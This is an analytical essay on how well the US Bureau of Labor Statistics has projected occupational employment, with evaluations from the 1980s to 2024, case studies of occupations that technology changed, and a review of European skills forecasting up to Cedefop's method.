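Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, argued that BLS's projections for the 1980s tended to underestimate the growth of skilled work relative to less skilled work. In 1981 BLS had expected professional, technical and managerial work to make up 28 percent of the jobs added from 1978 to 1990, and operatives, labourers and service workers to make up 34 percent. By 1989 the actual figures were 52 percent and 9 percent. The largest error was for managers, whose numbers grew by 57 percent rather than the projected 20 percent, a difference of 3.4 million jobs. The errors mattered outside BLS because some analysts had used its projections to argue that low-skilled jobs would increase relative to skilled ones.

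BLS had still done better than a rule that every occupation would grow at the same rate. Its average error in growth over 13 broad groups was 13.2 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the rule. But Bishop and Carter found another simple rule that did much better than BLS. It assumed that each group's share of jobs would keep changing until 1989 at the same rate as between 1972 and 1980, and its average error was 6.5 points. The comparison slightly favors this rule, which started two years later than the BLS projections. A version that adjusted for the business cycle had an error of 8.4 points, still well below that of BLS.

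They blamed a change of method. For its projections of the 1970s, BLS had extended trends in staffing patterns from the 1950 and 1960 censuses, and its errors had been far smaller. It then switched to its new employer survey, which by 1981 had collected only one round of data in most states and industries. One round cannot show a trend, so BLS mostly assumed that staffing patterns would stay the same. Analysts could override this assumption, but people at BLS saw projecting a big change as "going out on a limb".

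Like BLS, the trend rule failed to predict that clerical jobs would grow more slowly, and this is the weakness that matters most for a new technology. Bishop and Carter attribute the slowdown to the microcomputer. Businesses had bought only about 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, so the data up to that year showed almost no effect from them.

Editors at the BLS journal that published the article noted that job categories had changed in 1983, which made the 1990 projections extremely hard to check. BLS replied more fully after Bishop repeated the charge in 1996, this time about the 1984–95 projections, and said that Bishop had used the wrong data. Bishop had measured job growth with a survey of households, in which workers describe their own jobs, while BLS bases its projections on a survey of employers. Professional, technical and managerial jobs made up 58.3 percent of growth in the household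 data but 38.5 percent in the employer data, close to the 35.5 percent that BLS had projected.

BLS had a point, but it does not fully answer the criticism. Bishop and Carter had already checked their results for the 1980s against the employer survey. The error for professional and technical jobs disappeared, but the errors for managers and low-skilled work did not. Rosenthal's figures, based on BLS data, also show professional jobs growing by 36 percent between 1984 and 1995, compared with the 21 percent BLS had projected. BLS's own review of its 1990 projections, *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment*, found that the agency had projected average growth for too many occupations and had underestimated growth in most of the fast-growing ones.

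The reply also shows how uncertain the "actual" figures are. The two surveys differed by about 20 percentage points on how much of the growth had been in skilled work, while BLS admitted to an error of 3 points.

### The projections to 2000 and 2006

The pattern by skill did not last. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) found that BLS had again projected too little growth in professional jobs, 24.0 percent against an actual 39.8 percent. But it had also projected too little for machine operators, fabricators and labourers, 1.1 percent against an actual 13.6 percent. About half of that second gap reflects total employment growing faster than projected. Alpert and Auyer attribute the group's unexpectedly large share of job growth mainly to BLS having overestimated the effect of automation. BLS had previously made the opposite mistake of being slow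 to project declines.

Alpert and Auyer then recalculated each projection twice, once with the correct number of jobs in every industry and once with the correct staffing patterns. Staffing patterns were the main source of error, and they are also where BLS makes most of its judgements about technology. Some projections were accurate only because errors had cancelled out. BLS correctly projected 290,000 file clerks, but with correct industry totals the projection would have been 12 percent off.

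Errors also offset each other in the labour force projection for 2000. Stekler and Thomas found that BLS had projected 141.1 million people, only 0.2 million too many, because the Census Bureau had underestimated the population and BLS had overestimated the share of people who would work. With the correct population, the projection would have been 3.8 million too high. Stekler and Thomas concluded that in most cases the BLS projections for 2000 were about as accurate as simple extrapolations.

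The 1996–2006 edition was an early test of the greater willingness to project declines. Wyatt (2010), in *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, compared it with four simple rules:

| | Dissimilarity index | Average error in level, weighted by size of occupation | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS projection | 7.6% | 15.3% | 66.2% |
| Every occupation keeps its share of jobs | 8.1% | 16.4% | 67.7% |
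| Trend line through 1986–96 | 7.9% | 16.1% | 64.7% |
| Growth of 1986–96 repeated | 9.6% | 21.2% | 66.9% |
| Growth of 1991–96 continued | 9.5% | 20.2% | 64.0% |

BLS had the smallest errors by a narrow margin, but two of the rules scored higher on direction. The constant-share rule projects that every occupation will grow by 14 percent, the rate BLS projected for total employment, so its score of 67.7 percent is the proportion of occupations that grew. BLS had projected far more declines than before, and it scored slightly lower on direction than it would have if it had projected none. It had evidently put many of the declines in the wrong occupations, although changes in job categories make this result less reliable.

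The table also shows that the choice of benchmark matters. Extending past trends in shares was the best rule for the 1980s in Bishop and Carter's study, which used about a dozen broad groups. Repeating past growth was the worst rule for 1996–2006 in Wyatt's study, which used detailed occupations. Past growth is much more erratic in detailed occupations than in broad groups.

### The official evaluations of 2002 to 2024

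BLS's latest *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, from April 2026, reports that its projections for 2014 to 2024 correctly anticipated growth or decline for 86 percent of occupational groups. Over detailed occupations, BLS scored 19.6, against 21.1 for the constant-share benchmark. BLS was closer for 475 occupations and the benchmark for 345. Halving the scores gives the proportion of jobs placed in the wrong occupation, about 9.8 percent for BLS and 10.6 percent for the benchmark. Together, BLS's population projections, input-output tables and expert judgement removed 7 percent of the error that comes from assuming that occupations' shares of employment stay constant.

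The five earlier evaluations with the same benchmark give similar results:

| Period | Projected growth in employment | Actual growth | Direction right | BLS score | Benchmark score | BLS closer | Benchmark closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–12 | 14.8% | 0.9% | 84% | none given | none given | none given | none given |
| 2004–14 | 13.0% | 3.4% | 82% | 13.6 | 15.6 | 439 | 320 |
| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 78% | 14.5 | 15.8 | 461 | 298 |
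| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 78% | 14.7 | 15.8 | 413 | 324 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 77% (groups) | 17.1 | 17.8 | 432 | 316 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 86% (groups) | 19.6 | 21.1 | 475 | 345 |

BLS's error has been smaller than the benchmark's every time, by a modest margin that ranged from 4 percent in 2012–22 to 13 percent in 2004–14.

The two latest direction scores are for groups of occupations and the others are for single occupations, which are harder to get right, so the 86 percent does not show an improvement on the 78 percent of earlier rounds. In 2014–24, BLS expected two of the 22 major groups to shrink and four did. The 84 percent for 2002–12 is puzzlingly high. BLS had projected employment growth of almost 15 percent and employment hardly grew, so one would expect many of the occupations it thought would grow to have shrunk.

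BLS has also tested its advice to look at relative size by checking whether it had correctly identified the occupations that would grow faster than the economy as a whole. It was right 52 percent of the time for 2008–18. BLS reports a rate of 57 percent for 2006–16 and about the same for the two rounds before. If roughly half of all occupations grow faster than average, these rates are not much better than chance. The rate in the 2012–22 evaluation was higher, at 67 percent, but that is again for groups of occupations.

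### Where the benchmark won

The 2014–24 results for major groups show what BLS was good at. The benchmark assumes that a group's share of jobs stays the same, so its error is the amount by which the share changed.

| Major group | BLS error | Benchmark error |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 1.44 | 2.07 |
| Production | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 0.04 | 0.55 |
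| Computer and mathematical | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Management | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Education, training and library | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Transportation and material moving | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Healthcare support | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Over all 22 groups, BLS scored 9.6 and the benchmark 11.5. Almost nine-tenths of BLS's lead came from the first three rows of the table. The benchmark won in nine groups. Healthcare support's share of jobs barely moved, while BLS had expected it to change by nearly half a percentage point. Management's share moved by more than two points, and BLS's error was slightly larger than that, which implies that it had expected a small move in the opposite direction. Bishop and Carter found the largest error of the 1980s in management, and the benchmark has beaten BLS there in each of the last four evaluations.

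BLS has beaten the benchmark in office work, production and computing in all six evaluations. Technology has heavily affected these groups, so this is evidence that BLS can identify the direction of long-running changes. But the benchmark assumes no change, so it is easiest to beat where a trend has been running for decades, and beating it does not show that BLS can anticipate a new trend.

Comparing projections with a trend line would be a harder test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does this for its industry projections, and those for 2012–22 were less accurate than the trend line in several sectors. For federal government employment, the trend line missed by 5 percent and BLS by 16 percent. BLS's standard evaluation of its occupational projections doesn't include this comparison.

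### Recessions, reclassified jobs and missing occupations

All these scores depend on the year in which the projection ends. Three of the six recent rounds ended while employment was still recovering from the recession of 2007–09, so the assumption of full employment was wrong. The 2014–24 projections were too low, because BLS did not foresee how strongly employment would grow after that recession and after the pandemic. Rosenthal argues that BLS means its projections to apply to a period around the final year. On that view, some of its older totals look very accurate. The projections for 1980 and 1995 were 4 to 6 percent too low for those years, but within 1 percent of actual employment two years earlier.

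Comparing shares removes only part of this problem, since booms and slumps affect some occupations more than others. The 1996–2006 round ended near the peak of a housing boom. The number of construction managers nearly doubled, according to Wyatt, although BLS had projected 18 percent growth. If the round had ended in 2010, the same projection might have looked too high.

BLS has never evaluated some of its projections. It skipped 2010–20 because the pandemic had distorted the figures for 2020. It skipped the projections to 1985 because, as Rosenthal (1992) explains, the job categories had changed too much. It also did not evaluate its 2014–24 projections of the labour force and the whole economy, according to its *Projections Evaluations Homepage*. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the error in the occupational projections for 2014–24 came from errors in those projections.

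Changes in job categories can also make forecasts look less accurate than they were. The employer survey counted 8.3 million managers in 1998 and 5.9 million in 2006. Wyatt thinks the most likely reason is that BLS adopted a stricter definition of "manager" between those years. As a result, the number of financial managers appears to have fallen by 37 percent over a decade in which BLS projected growth of 18 percent. The average error for managerial occupations was 67 percent, more than double the average for all occupations.

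Evaluators usually leave out occupations whose categories no longer match. Wyatt could compare only about half of the occupations. In the 2008–18 evaluation, 81 of 840 were not comparable. For 1980–90, the decade in which microcomputers spread through American offices, BLS could evaluate just 19 percent of the occupations it had projected. Statisticians revise the categories partly to capture new kinds of work, so the occupations that drop out probably tend to be those whose work has changed most.

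When BLS evaluated its 2012–22 projections, it compared only occupations whose category was the same at both ends of the decade. For 2014–24, it converted the old categories into the new ones so that it could include every occupation. Where a category had been split, it divided the workers using ratios based on earlier employment. As a result, part of the "actual" employment in the changed occupations is also an estimate.

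## Occupations that technology changed, projected and actual

The average errors in BLS's evaluations cover both occupations that technology transformed and hundreds that it barely affected. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel, 2022), an article in BLS's own journal, focuses on occupations that widely cited works on automation gave as examples of work that robots and AI would soon take over. BLS has both projected and actual figures from 2008 to 2018 for 26 of them. The table shows six for which BLS's projections were off by a wide margin.

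| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 | Change in 1999–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 426,700 | −2.9% | −41.3% | −30.4% |
| Telemarketers | 341,600 | −11.1% | −50.9% | −36.6% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 168,300 | +8.1% | −20.5% | −35.9% |
| Journalists | 69,300 | −6.3% | −28.3% | −19.6% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,252,400 | +17.7% | +32.0% | +22.7% |
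| Freight and stock movers | 2,317,300 | −0.8% | +27.5% | +4.9% |

The last column comes from BLS's employer survey, which leaves out the self-employed, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. It still shows that the four shrinking occupations had lost about a fifth or more of their jobs in the previous decade. BLS projected that three of them would shrink much more slowly and that the fourth would grow.

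Assuming that each occupation would repeat its 1999–2009 growth rate would have produced a closer forecast than BLS's for all six. BLS did not yet have the 2009 figures, but it had most of the decade's data. Over all 26 occupations, this rule and BLS were each closer 13 times. The rule was more accurate for every occupation that later lost more than a fifth of its jobs, but much less accurate than BLS for several that had been booming. Employment of loan officers, for example, had grown by 49.0 percent and then fell by 3.5 percent, while BLS projected growth of 10.1 percent. BLS tends to assume that an unusual trend will moderate, which helped it avoid large errors for the booming occupations but caused them for the collapsing ones.

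### What drove the six changes

Ticket agents are the clearest case of technological displacement. Websites took over much of their work by letting travellers book seats themselves.

Journalists lost jobs to technology less directly. Readers and advertisers moved to the internet and social media, and many established news outlets lost the income that had paid for reporters. A forecaster who considered only which of a journalist's tasks a computer could do would have missed this main threat to the occupation.

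BLS's researchers attributed the decline in telemarketing jobs mostly to "do not call" registries and caller ID. Caller ID is a technology, but it helps people avoid sales calls rather than automating them. To forecast this decline accurately, BLS would have had to foresee how regulation and household habits would affect the industry, and a perfect forecast of automation would not have helped much.

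Computer programmers look like the most dramatic case of displacement after telemarketers, but the figure is misleading. BLS attributed the continuing decline mainly to offshoring, the movement of work to other countries. Job titles probably matter at least as much. BLS counted software engineers separately from programmers, and their number grew by 50 percent, compared with a projected 32 percent:

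| | Jobs in 2008 | Projected for 2018 | Actual in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 426,700 | 414,400 | 250,300 |
| Software engineers | 909,600 | 1,204,900 | 1,365,500 |
| Both | 1,336,300 | 1,619,300 | 1,615,800 |

BLS's projection for the two occupations together was 3,500 jobs too high, an error of 0.2 percent. BLS accurately projected how many people would build software, but not which job titles employers would give them. A college that closed its programming course in 2018 because the occupation had shrunk by 41 percent would have made a serious mistake.

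The other two occupations grew much faster than BLS expected. The number of customer service representatives rose by 720,200 even though companies were installing automated phone menus and moving call centres abroad. BLS underestimated the growth in labourers who move freight and stock by 655,200, its largest error in number of jobs. Handel points to online shopping, which probably created far more warehouse work than machines removed.

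Of the four declines in the first table, only the decline in ticket agents is clearly due to a technology that did the workers' job. Other large changes in the list are harder to explain. The number of surgeons apparently fell by 30.0 percent, although BLS had projected 17.0 percent growth. Handel doubts that surgical robots were responsible. Much of the change may come from how the surveys classified doctors.

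### Typists and word processors

The best-documented case of BLS misjudging a technology is its 1984 projection for typists and word processors. *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections* (Veneri, 1997) compared BLS's 1984 projections with actual employment in 1995. BLS had projected that employment of typists and word processors would rise 3.5 percent, from 922,000 to 954,000, but it fell 28.1 percent, to 662,000.

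BLS had seen the technology coming. Its analysts expected word-processing equipment to reduce the need for typists in every industry and lowered their projected staffing patterns accordingly:

| | 1984 | Projected for 1995 | Actual in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 106.7 million | 122.8 million | 130.0 million |
| Typists and word processors | 922,000 | 954,000 | 662,000 |
| Typists' share of all jobs | 0.86% | 0.78% | 0.51% |

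BLS projected that typists' share of employment would fall by 10 percent, but it fell by 41 percent. Because BLS expected total employment to grow by 15 percent, it still projected a small rise in the number of typists. The analysts correctly predicted the direction of the technology's effect, but anyone who read only the published growth rate would have thought typing was a stable occupation.

BLS misjudged the size of the adjustment for two reasons. It assumed that a very large number of workplaces already had word-processing equipment, so it did not expect the decline to speed up. It also failed to anticipate how much computers would improve. The decline depended on what the next generation of equipment could do, and counting the offices that owned the current generation gave no information about that. Such a count is a sensible guide for a machine that offices buy only once.

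When Veneri recalculated the projection for typists with the actual number of jobs in each industry, the error rose from 44.0 percent to 55.5 percent. The economy had grown faster than BLS expected, which had offset part of the error in the original projection. With the actual staffing patterns instead, the error would have been 8.2 percent.

BLS did much better with two other groups of office workers who faced the same wave of equipment. It projected that the number of stenographers would fall by 41.2 percent, and it fell by about 39 percent. It projected 10.5 percent growth for secretaries, and their number grew by 11.6 percent. Its method can therefore project a large decline accurately, at least when analysts are convinced that one is under way.

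The evaluation found a similar mistake for programmers. BLS had projected that their employment would grow by 77.6 percent, but it grew by 26.9 percent. BLS expected cheaper and more versatile computers to spread everywhere and require people to program them. Computers did spread, but they also became easier to use, so other computer professionals and ordinary users took over tasks that only programmers had been able to do. Employment of systems analysts and computer scientists grew by 180.8 percent, compared with a projected 64.4 percent. As in 2008–18, BLS projected the whole field more accurately than the occupations within it. Its figure was 40 percent too high for programmers and 42 percent too low for analysts and computer scientists, but 9 percent too low for the two groups combined.

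Typing jobs continued to decline long after the personal computer was introduced. According to Handel, the number of people employed as word processors and typists fell from 271,310 in 1999 to 53,130 in 2018.

### Data scientists and other growth that BLS missed

Failing to predict job growth matters as much to a college deciding what to teach as failing to predict job losses, though people who worry about displacement pay less attention to it. For example, *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner 2024) reports that the number of data scientists grew by 553 percent when BLS had projected 23 percent, and that there had been early signs of the demand.

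In its 2019–29 projections, BLS counted 33,200 data scientists in 2019, a group that included a few other mathematical workers, and projected 43,400 by 2029, a rise of 30.7 percent. BLS's *Critical and analytical thinking*, a table that lists occupations by how much they need that skill, gives 202,900 for 2023, about six times the 2019 figure.

Much of the recorded growth in data scientists is probably not real. BLS had no separate category for them until it adopted a new classification in 2019. Before that, they would have been counted as statisticians, as operations research analysts or in a leftover category. BLS's employer survey also pools three years of responses, so the count for a new category takes time to reach its full level. The "miscellaneous mathematical occupations" category had only 2,300 workers in 2018, and the count of 33,200 a year later is hard to explain except as relabelling.

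But neighbouring occupations grew too, so relabelling cannot account for all of it. From 2008 to 2018, the number of statisticians grew by 96.7 percent, compared with the 13.1 percent BLS had projected. The number of operations research analysts grew by 74.1 percent, compared with a projected 22.0 percent. The leftover category for computing, "computer occupations, all other", gained 203,400 jobs, when BLS had expected 27,500. A projection by occupation cannot list a job separately until the classification names it, but a leftover category that nearly doubles in size is a sign that such jobs are appearing. Both BLS and colleges could have monitored the category for this kind of growth.

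The economist David Deming found that the share of American jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5 percent in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, as reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market* (2025).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now ranks data scientists among the ten fastest-growing occupations. It projects growth of 34.6 percent from 2025 to 2035, up from 33.5 percent in the previous edition, according to BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026). These rates are close to the 2019 figure of 30.7 percent, which proved far too low. That does not mean the new projections are also too low, because the relabelling that inflated the earlier growth should be mostly over.

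### Types of error

The misses fall into four types, and each one hurts different people.

| Type of error | Occupation and period | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline seen but too small | Telemarketers, 2008–18 | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| | Farm workers, 1984–95 | −13.8% | −30.9% |
| Decline missed | Typists and word processors, 1984–95 | +3.5% | −28.1% |
| | Switchboard operators, 1984–95 | +29.1% | −7.0% |
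| Growth missed or too small | Systems analysts and computer scientists, 1984–95 | +64.4% | +180.8% |
| | Statisticians, 2008–18 | +13.1% | +96.7% |
| Decline wrongly expected | Forklift and industrial truck operators, 1984–95 | −10.6% | +11.8% |
| | College and university faculty, 1984–95 | −13.8% | +11.8% |

When BLS projects a decline but underestimates its size, workers already in the occupation get too little warning. Colleges also have little reason to close a course, because a projected loss of 3 or 6 percent over ten years looks harmless next to thousands of openings from retirements. The error does not harm a student who avoids every shrinking occupation, but few people use the figures that way.

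A missed decline is worse, because the projection recommends the occupation. BLS expected 74,000 more switchboard operators by 1995, and there were 18,000 fewer.

When forecasts miss growth in an occupation, people miss opportunities they never hear about, and employers may have to manage without trained staff for a few years. This error seems the easiest to repair, since the rise in wages and vacancies is publicly visible and short courses can train more workers.

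Wrongly projected declines are less common, but one was in college teaching. BLS projected that colleges would need fewer teachers because the Department of Education expected enrolment to drop as the population aged 18 to 24 shrank. Colleges admitted more older students, and a larger proportion of young people enrolled. The projection would have misled anyone who relied on it to decide against an academic career, even though it was based on demography, which forecasters usually regard as the most reliable part of their work.

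Of the 12 occupations on Handel's list that shrank between 2008 and 2018, BLS had projected a decline for four. It missed the other eight, although two of these hardly changed and several others lost less than 10 percent. It wrongly projected a decline for two occupations, freight movers and farm workers. Five occupations grew by more than projected, though financial advisors did so only barely. Seven grew by less, at least partly because the economy added fewer jobs than BLS expected.

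Heppner argues that BLS often gets the direction right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The 26 occupations support a milder version of this argument. BLS projected that they would grow or shrink by 9.9 percent on average, ignoring the sign, and the actual average was 16.2 percent. Heppner recommends that BLS publish ranges, examine long-run charts before departing from a trend, and justify each departure. The record of programmers, telemarketers and ticket agents strongly supports the recommendation to justify departures.

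### How often occupations shrink steeply

Examples like these are memorable, which makes it easy to overestimate how common they are. Handel therefore calculated growth rates for all 669 occupations that BLS's employer survey tracked consistently from 1999 to 2018:

| Change per decade, 1999–2018 | Share of occupations | Share of 1999 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Shrank by 50% or more | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Shrank by 25% or more | 15.1% | 9.0% |
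| Grew or shrank by up to 10% | 30.9% | 51.2% |
| Grew by 50% or more | 8.2% | 2.7% |

(The second row includes the first.) An occupation that shrinks by 25 percent per decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in twenty years. About one occupation in seven shrank that much, but these tended to be small, so fewer than one worker in ten had started out in one of them. Someone who knows nothing about an occupation could use these figures as a starting estimate and then adjust for what they learn.

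Of the 26 occupations that writers on automation had singled out as vulnerable, four shrank by at least 25 percent from 2008 to 2018: programmers, telemarketers, journalists and surgeons. That is 15 percent, the same proportion as among occupations in general. The writers were looking further ahead, often to 2030, but over the first decade they identified steep declines no better than if they had picked occupations at random.

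Most of the largest losses came from decades-old technologies. Handel lists the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018, which together shrank by 61 percent. Data entry keyers lost the most, 345,290 jobs, followed by telemarketers, programmers and sewing machine operators. The list also includes file clerks, switchboard operators and mail sorters. Trade and offshoring contributed, especially in clothing and textiles. Businesses began buying microcomputers in large numbers in the early 1980s, and the machines were still eliminating typing and data entry jobs more than thirty years later.

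In most of these cases, the technology was already in use and the decline had already started, which weakens the excuse that BLS could not have known about the inventions responsible. BLS misjudged how long the declines would last and how far they would go.

The 30 occupations were still a small part of the labour market. They lost 3.7 million jobs over 19 years, while the 669 occupations together gained 19.5 million.

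### Whether job losses have accelerated

Handel mainly set out to test whether AI and robots represent a break with earlier technology. If they do, the occupations most exposed to them should have begun to shrink faster after about 2010. Handel divided the examples into those that earlier computers had already affected and those where only the newer technology seemed relevant. The second group includes ten occupations with figures for 2008 to 2018, among them truck drivers, translators, cleaners and fast food workers. Employment in these ten grew by 13.9 percent, about twice the rate for all jobs and faster than the 8.7 percent BLS had projected.

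In 2012 a start-up demonstrated a machine that supposedly made 350 hamburgers an hour, and some people expected such machines to cut fast food employment by a quarter or a half by about 2030. Fast food employment grew by 29.7 percent from 2008 to 2018. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, yet the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 percent over the same decade. One author wrote that tax software had done the work of "hundreds of thousands" of tax preparers, but the occupation has never had 100,000 workers.

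Radiologists are the best-known example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton was pessimistic about radiology jobs over the following five to ten years. BLS does not count radiologists separately, but American Medical Association figures show that the number treating patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all physicians fell slightly, from 4.35 to 4.26 percent.

Handel concludes that job losses did not accelerate in general and that earlier trends continued. He explains that occupations contain many kinds of job, jobs contain many tasks, and cheaper output can increase demand. For example, lawyers spend only about 4 percent of their billed hours reviewing documents, so software that did this perfectly would leave most of their work unchanged.

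The conclusion is sound for the period it covers, although employment of programmers, telemarketers and journalists fell faster in 2008–18 than in the decade before. Handel can reasonably answer that AI did not cause this acceleration.

Half of the argument also rests on BLS's projections for 2019 to 2029, which showed only gradual change. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who started much of the debate by estimating that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk, object that BLS projections lag behind technology. If they are right, these projections are not evidence that change will be gradual.

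Handel replies that the 2008–18 projections performed well for the occupations as a group, which grew by 7.5 percent when BLS had projected 7.8 percent. This is true but a weak defence, because large errors for individual occupations cancelled out. The projected total was only 98,300 jobs too high, but the absolute errors for the 26 occupations total about 3.3 million jobs.

Several of the 2019–29 projections can already be compared with later counts:

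| Occupation | Jobs in 2019 | Projected for 2029 | Later count | Projected change, 2019–29 | Change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 3,018,800 | 2,959,800 | 2,666,000 (2025) | −2.0% | −11.7% |
| Computer programmers | 213,900 | 193,800 | 139,400 (2023) | −9.4% | −34.8% |
| Paralegals | 337,800 | 373,100 | 404,900 (2025) | +10.4% | +19.9% |
| Personal financial advisors | 263,000 | 274,600 | 299,400 (2025) | +4.4% | +13.8% |

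All four occupations moved in the projected direction and passed the level projected for 2029 at least four years early. Changes in job categories and the pandemic may explain part of this, and four occupations are not a fair sample. Employment of fast food workers seems to be moving in the opposite direction from its projection. BLS projected growth from 4.0 to 4.5 million, but its employer survey showed 3.9 million in May 2025.

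The evidence so far partly supports Frey and Osborne's objection. BLS does seem to underestimate how much employment in an occupation will change, but it underestimated growth for paralegals and financial advisors, whose numbers automation researchers expected to fall. Correcting for the lag by assuming larger losses in every occupation would have been wrong for both.

BLS anticipated a turning point in customer service employment, which simple trend rules cannot do, but it greatly underestimated the drop. Employment had grown by 32.0 percent in the previous decade, and extending that trend would have given about 4 million jobs by 2029. BLS projected a slight decline instead.

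The Bureau of Labor Statistics now cites Handel's article in its projections for 2025 to 2035 as evidence that technology changes occupations gradually. This is partly circular, because Handel's evidence for the years after 2019 consists of BLS projections that already assumed gradual change. The employment figures for 1999 to 2019 do not have this problem, but they end more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

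### Customer service, clerical work and programming since 2023

The newest data come from the employer survey, in which BLS counted 2.9 million customer service representatives in May 2023 (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, May 2023). Their number fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald, which implies that about 2.6 million remained.

Secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices lost 31,030 jobs in the same year, or 1.8 percent. At that rate, the occupation would shrink by about a sixth in ten years. Heppner had criticised BLS for expecting the long decline in secretarial work to level off.

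AI may not explain these losses. BLS has flagged 18 occupations as exposed to it, with about 10 million jobs between them. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in these occupations fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while all employment rose by 0.8 percent. That fall is only about 20,000 jobs, far fewer than customer service lost by itself. If customer service is one of the 18, the other 17 must have gained roughly 110,000 jobs between them. Some of that gain came from medical secretaries, a fast-growing occupation in the group.

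The survey would also be slow to show a sudden change. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains in its technical note that the May 2025 estimates use responses collected between November 2022 and May 2025, so some of the data are from the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. If companies began replacing customer service staff with AI in 2025, most of the effect would appear only in later editions. On the other hand, companies have been moving this work abroad for decades, and the figures do not separate jobs lost to software from jobs moved to another country.

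BLS has repeatedly projected fairly mild declines in programmer jobs, of 2.9 percent for 2008–18, 9.4 percent for 2019–29, 9.6 percent for 2023–33 and 7.3 percent for 2025–35. Employment actually fell 41 percent from 2008 to 2018 and 35 percent from 2019 to 2023, so the current projection will hold only if the decline slows abruptly. As before, much of the work has probably continued under another title. BLS counted 1,469,200 software developers and testers together in 2019, and 1,717,800 developers alone in 2025.

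## European forecasts, from manpower planning to Cedefop

In the 1960s many European governments wanted more from skills forecasts than guidance for jobseekers. They wanted to work out how many places schools and universities should offer. The European Commission's *New Skills for New Jobs* (2008) describes the method, known as manpower planning. Planners estimated how many engineers, scientists and other workers each industry needed to produce a unit of output, and assumed that this number was fixed. The OECD's Mediterranean Regional Project applied the approach to six countries, from Portugal to Turkey. The calculation was a chain of multiplications, added up over all industries and occupations:

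workers needed with a qualification = Σ (output target × workers per unit of output × occupation's share of workers × share of the occupation needing the qualification)

Suppose a plan calls for 10 million tonnes of steel in ten years' time. Each million tonnes takes 1,000 workers, 5 percent of them are engineers, and every engineer needs a degree. The industry will then need 500 engineers. If it has 300 today and 60 will retire, universities must supply 260. But if output per worker turns out 25 percent higher than the planners assumed, 400 engineers are enough and universities need to supply only 160. The planners would have ordered over 60 percent too many university places because of one wrong assumption, even if the industry met its steel target.

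In 1973 the economists Bashir Ahamad and Mark Blaug published *The Practice of Manpower Forecasting*, a collection of case studies that compared manpower forecasts with what had happened in several countries. The errors were often large. Critics also objected, according to the European Commission's summary, that the models left out how supply and demand affect each other and how employers might replace one kind of worker with another, or workers with machines. A steelworks that cannot find engineers may promote technicians, and if graduates are plentiful it may hire them for jobs that technicians used to do, so the number of engineers it needs is not fixed.

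Manpower planning had "fallen into disrepute" by the time Wilson and Zukersteinova (2011) wrote *Anticipating changing skill needs*, a guide to the field. Forecasters now said they wanted to inform people's choices, not plan the education system. Their calculations changed less than their aims. Cedefop's forecast still works from output to workers, then to occupations and qualifications, but the shares it uses now follow trends.

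### How Cedefop makes its forecast

Cedefop published its first Europe-wide forecast of skill needs in 2008. In 2010 EU governments asked Cedefop to produce a new one every two years, according to its *Skills forecast*. National forecasts already existed, but they used different methods and job categories, so nobody could add them together.

The first step uses E3ME, a model of the whole economy that the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics built to study energy, the environment and the economy together. It forecasts output and employment in up to 41 industries in each country. The modellers estimated its equations from data for 1970 to 2004, according to Cedefop's *Future skill needs in Europe* (2008). For the countries that joined the EU in 2004, the data began only in 1993 and covered the transition from communism. The modellers therefore assumed that these economies would gradually come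 to behave like those of the older members.

E3ME represents technology as accumulated investment and spending on research and development, according to Cedefop's *Skills supply and demand in Europe* (2012). The baseline forecast continues their past trends. More technology can raise or lower employment in an industry, because machines save labour but also need people to design and operate them.

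The second step divides each industry's jobs among 27 occupations, using the European labour force survey. This is where Cedefop differs most from the BLS, whose economists judge for themselves how each occupation's share will change. Cedefop fitted a curve to each share for the years 1993 to 2006 and extended it:

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a + bt

Here s is the occupation's share of jobs in an industry, t is the year, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit past data. The curve keeps every share between 0 and 100 percent. If clerks fell from 12 to 10 percent of an industry's workers in the last ten years, the curve would predict a fall to 8.3 percent in the next ten. A straight line would predict 8 percent, and eventually a negative share.

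The share varies only with time, which stands in for technology and everything else. Cedefop would have preferred to include wages, technology and the organisation of work, but the data were too poor, and the simplest models gave the most reliable results. In the United States, Bishop and Carter's trend rule was more accurate than the BLS projections for the 1980s, which gives this choice some support, but that rule also missed the effect of microcomputers on clerical jobs.

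Cedefop's method could also miss rapid changes caused by new technology. A program checked each extended trend and rejected any that implied exceptionally rapid change, on the grounds that these usually came from quirks in the data. It then tried a different curve or held the share constant. This is sensible for small, noisy samples, but the program could remove a real collapse, like that of typists in American offices, because it might look just like a quirk.

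Experts from each country then review the results and can object to implausible ones. This review is the main safeguard against such errors, but it works only if the experts notice them.

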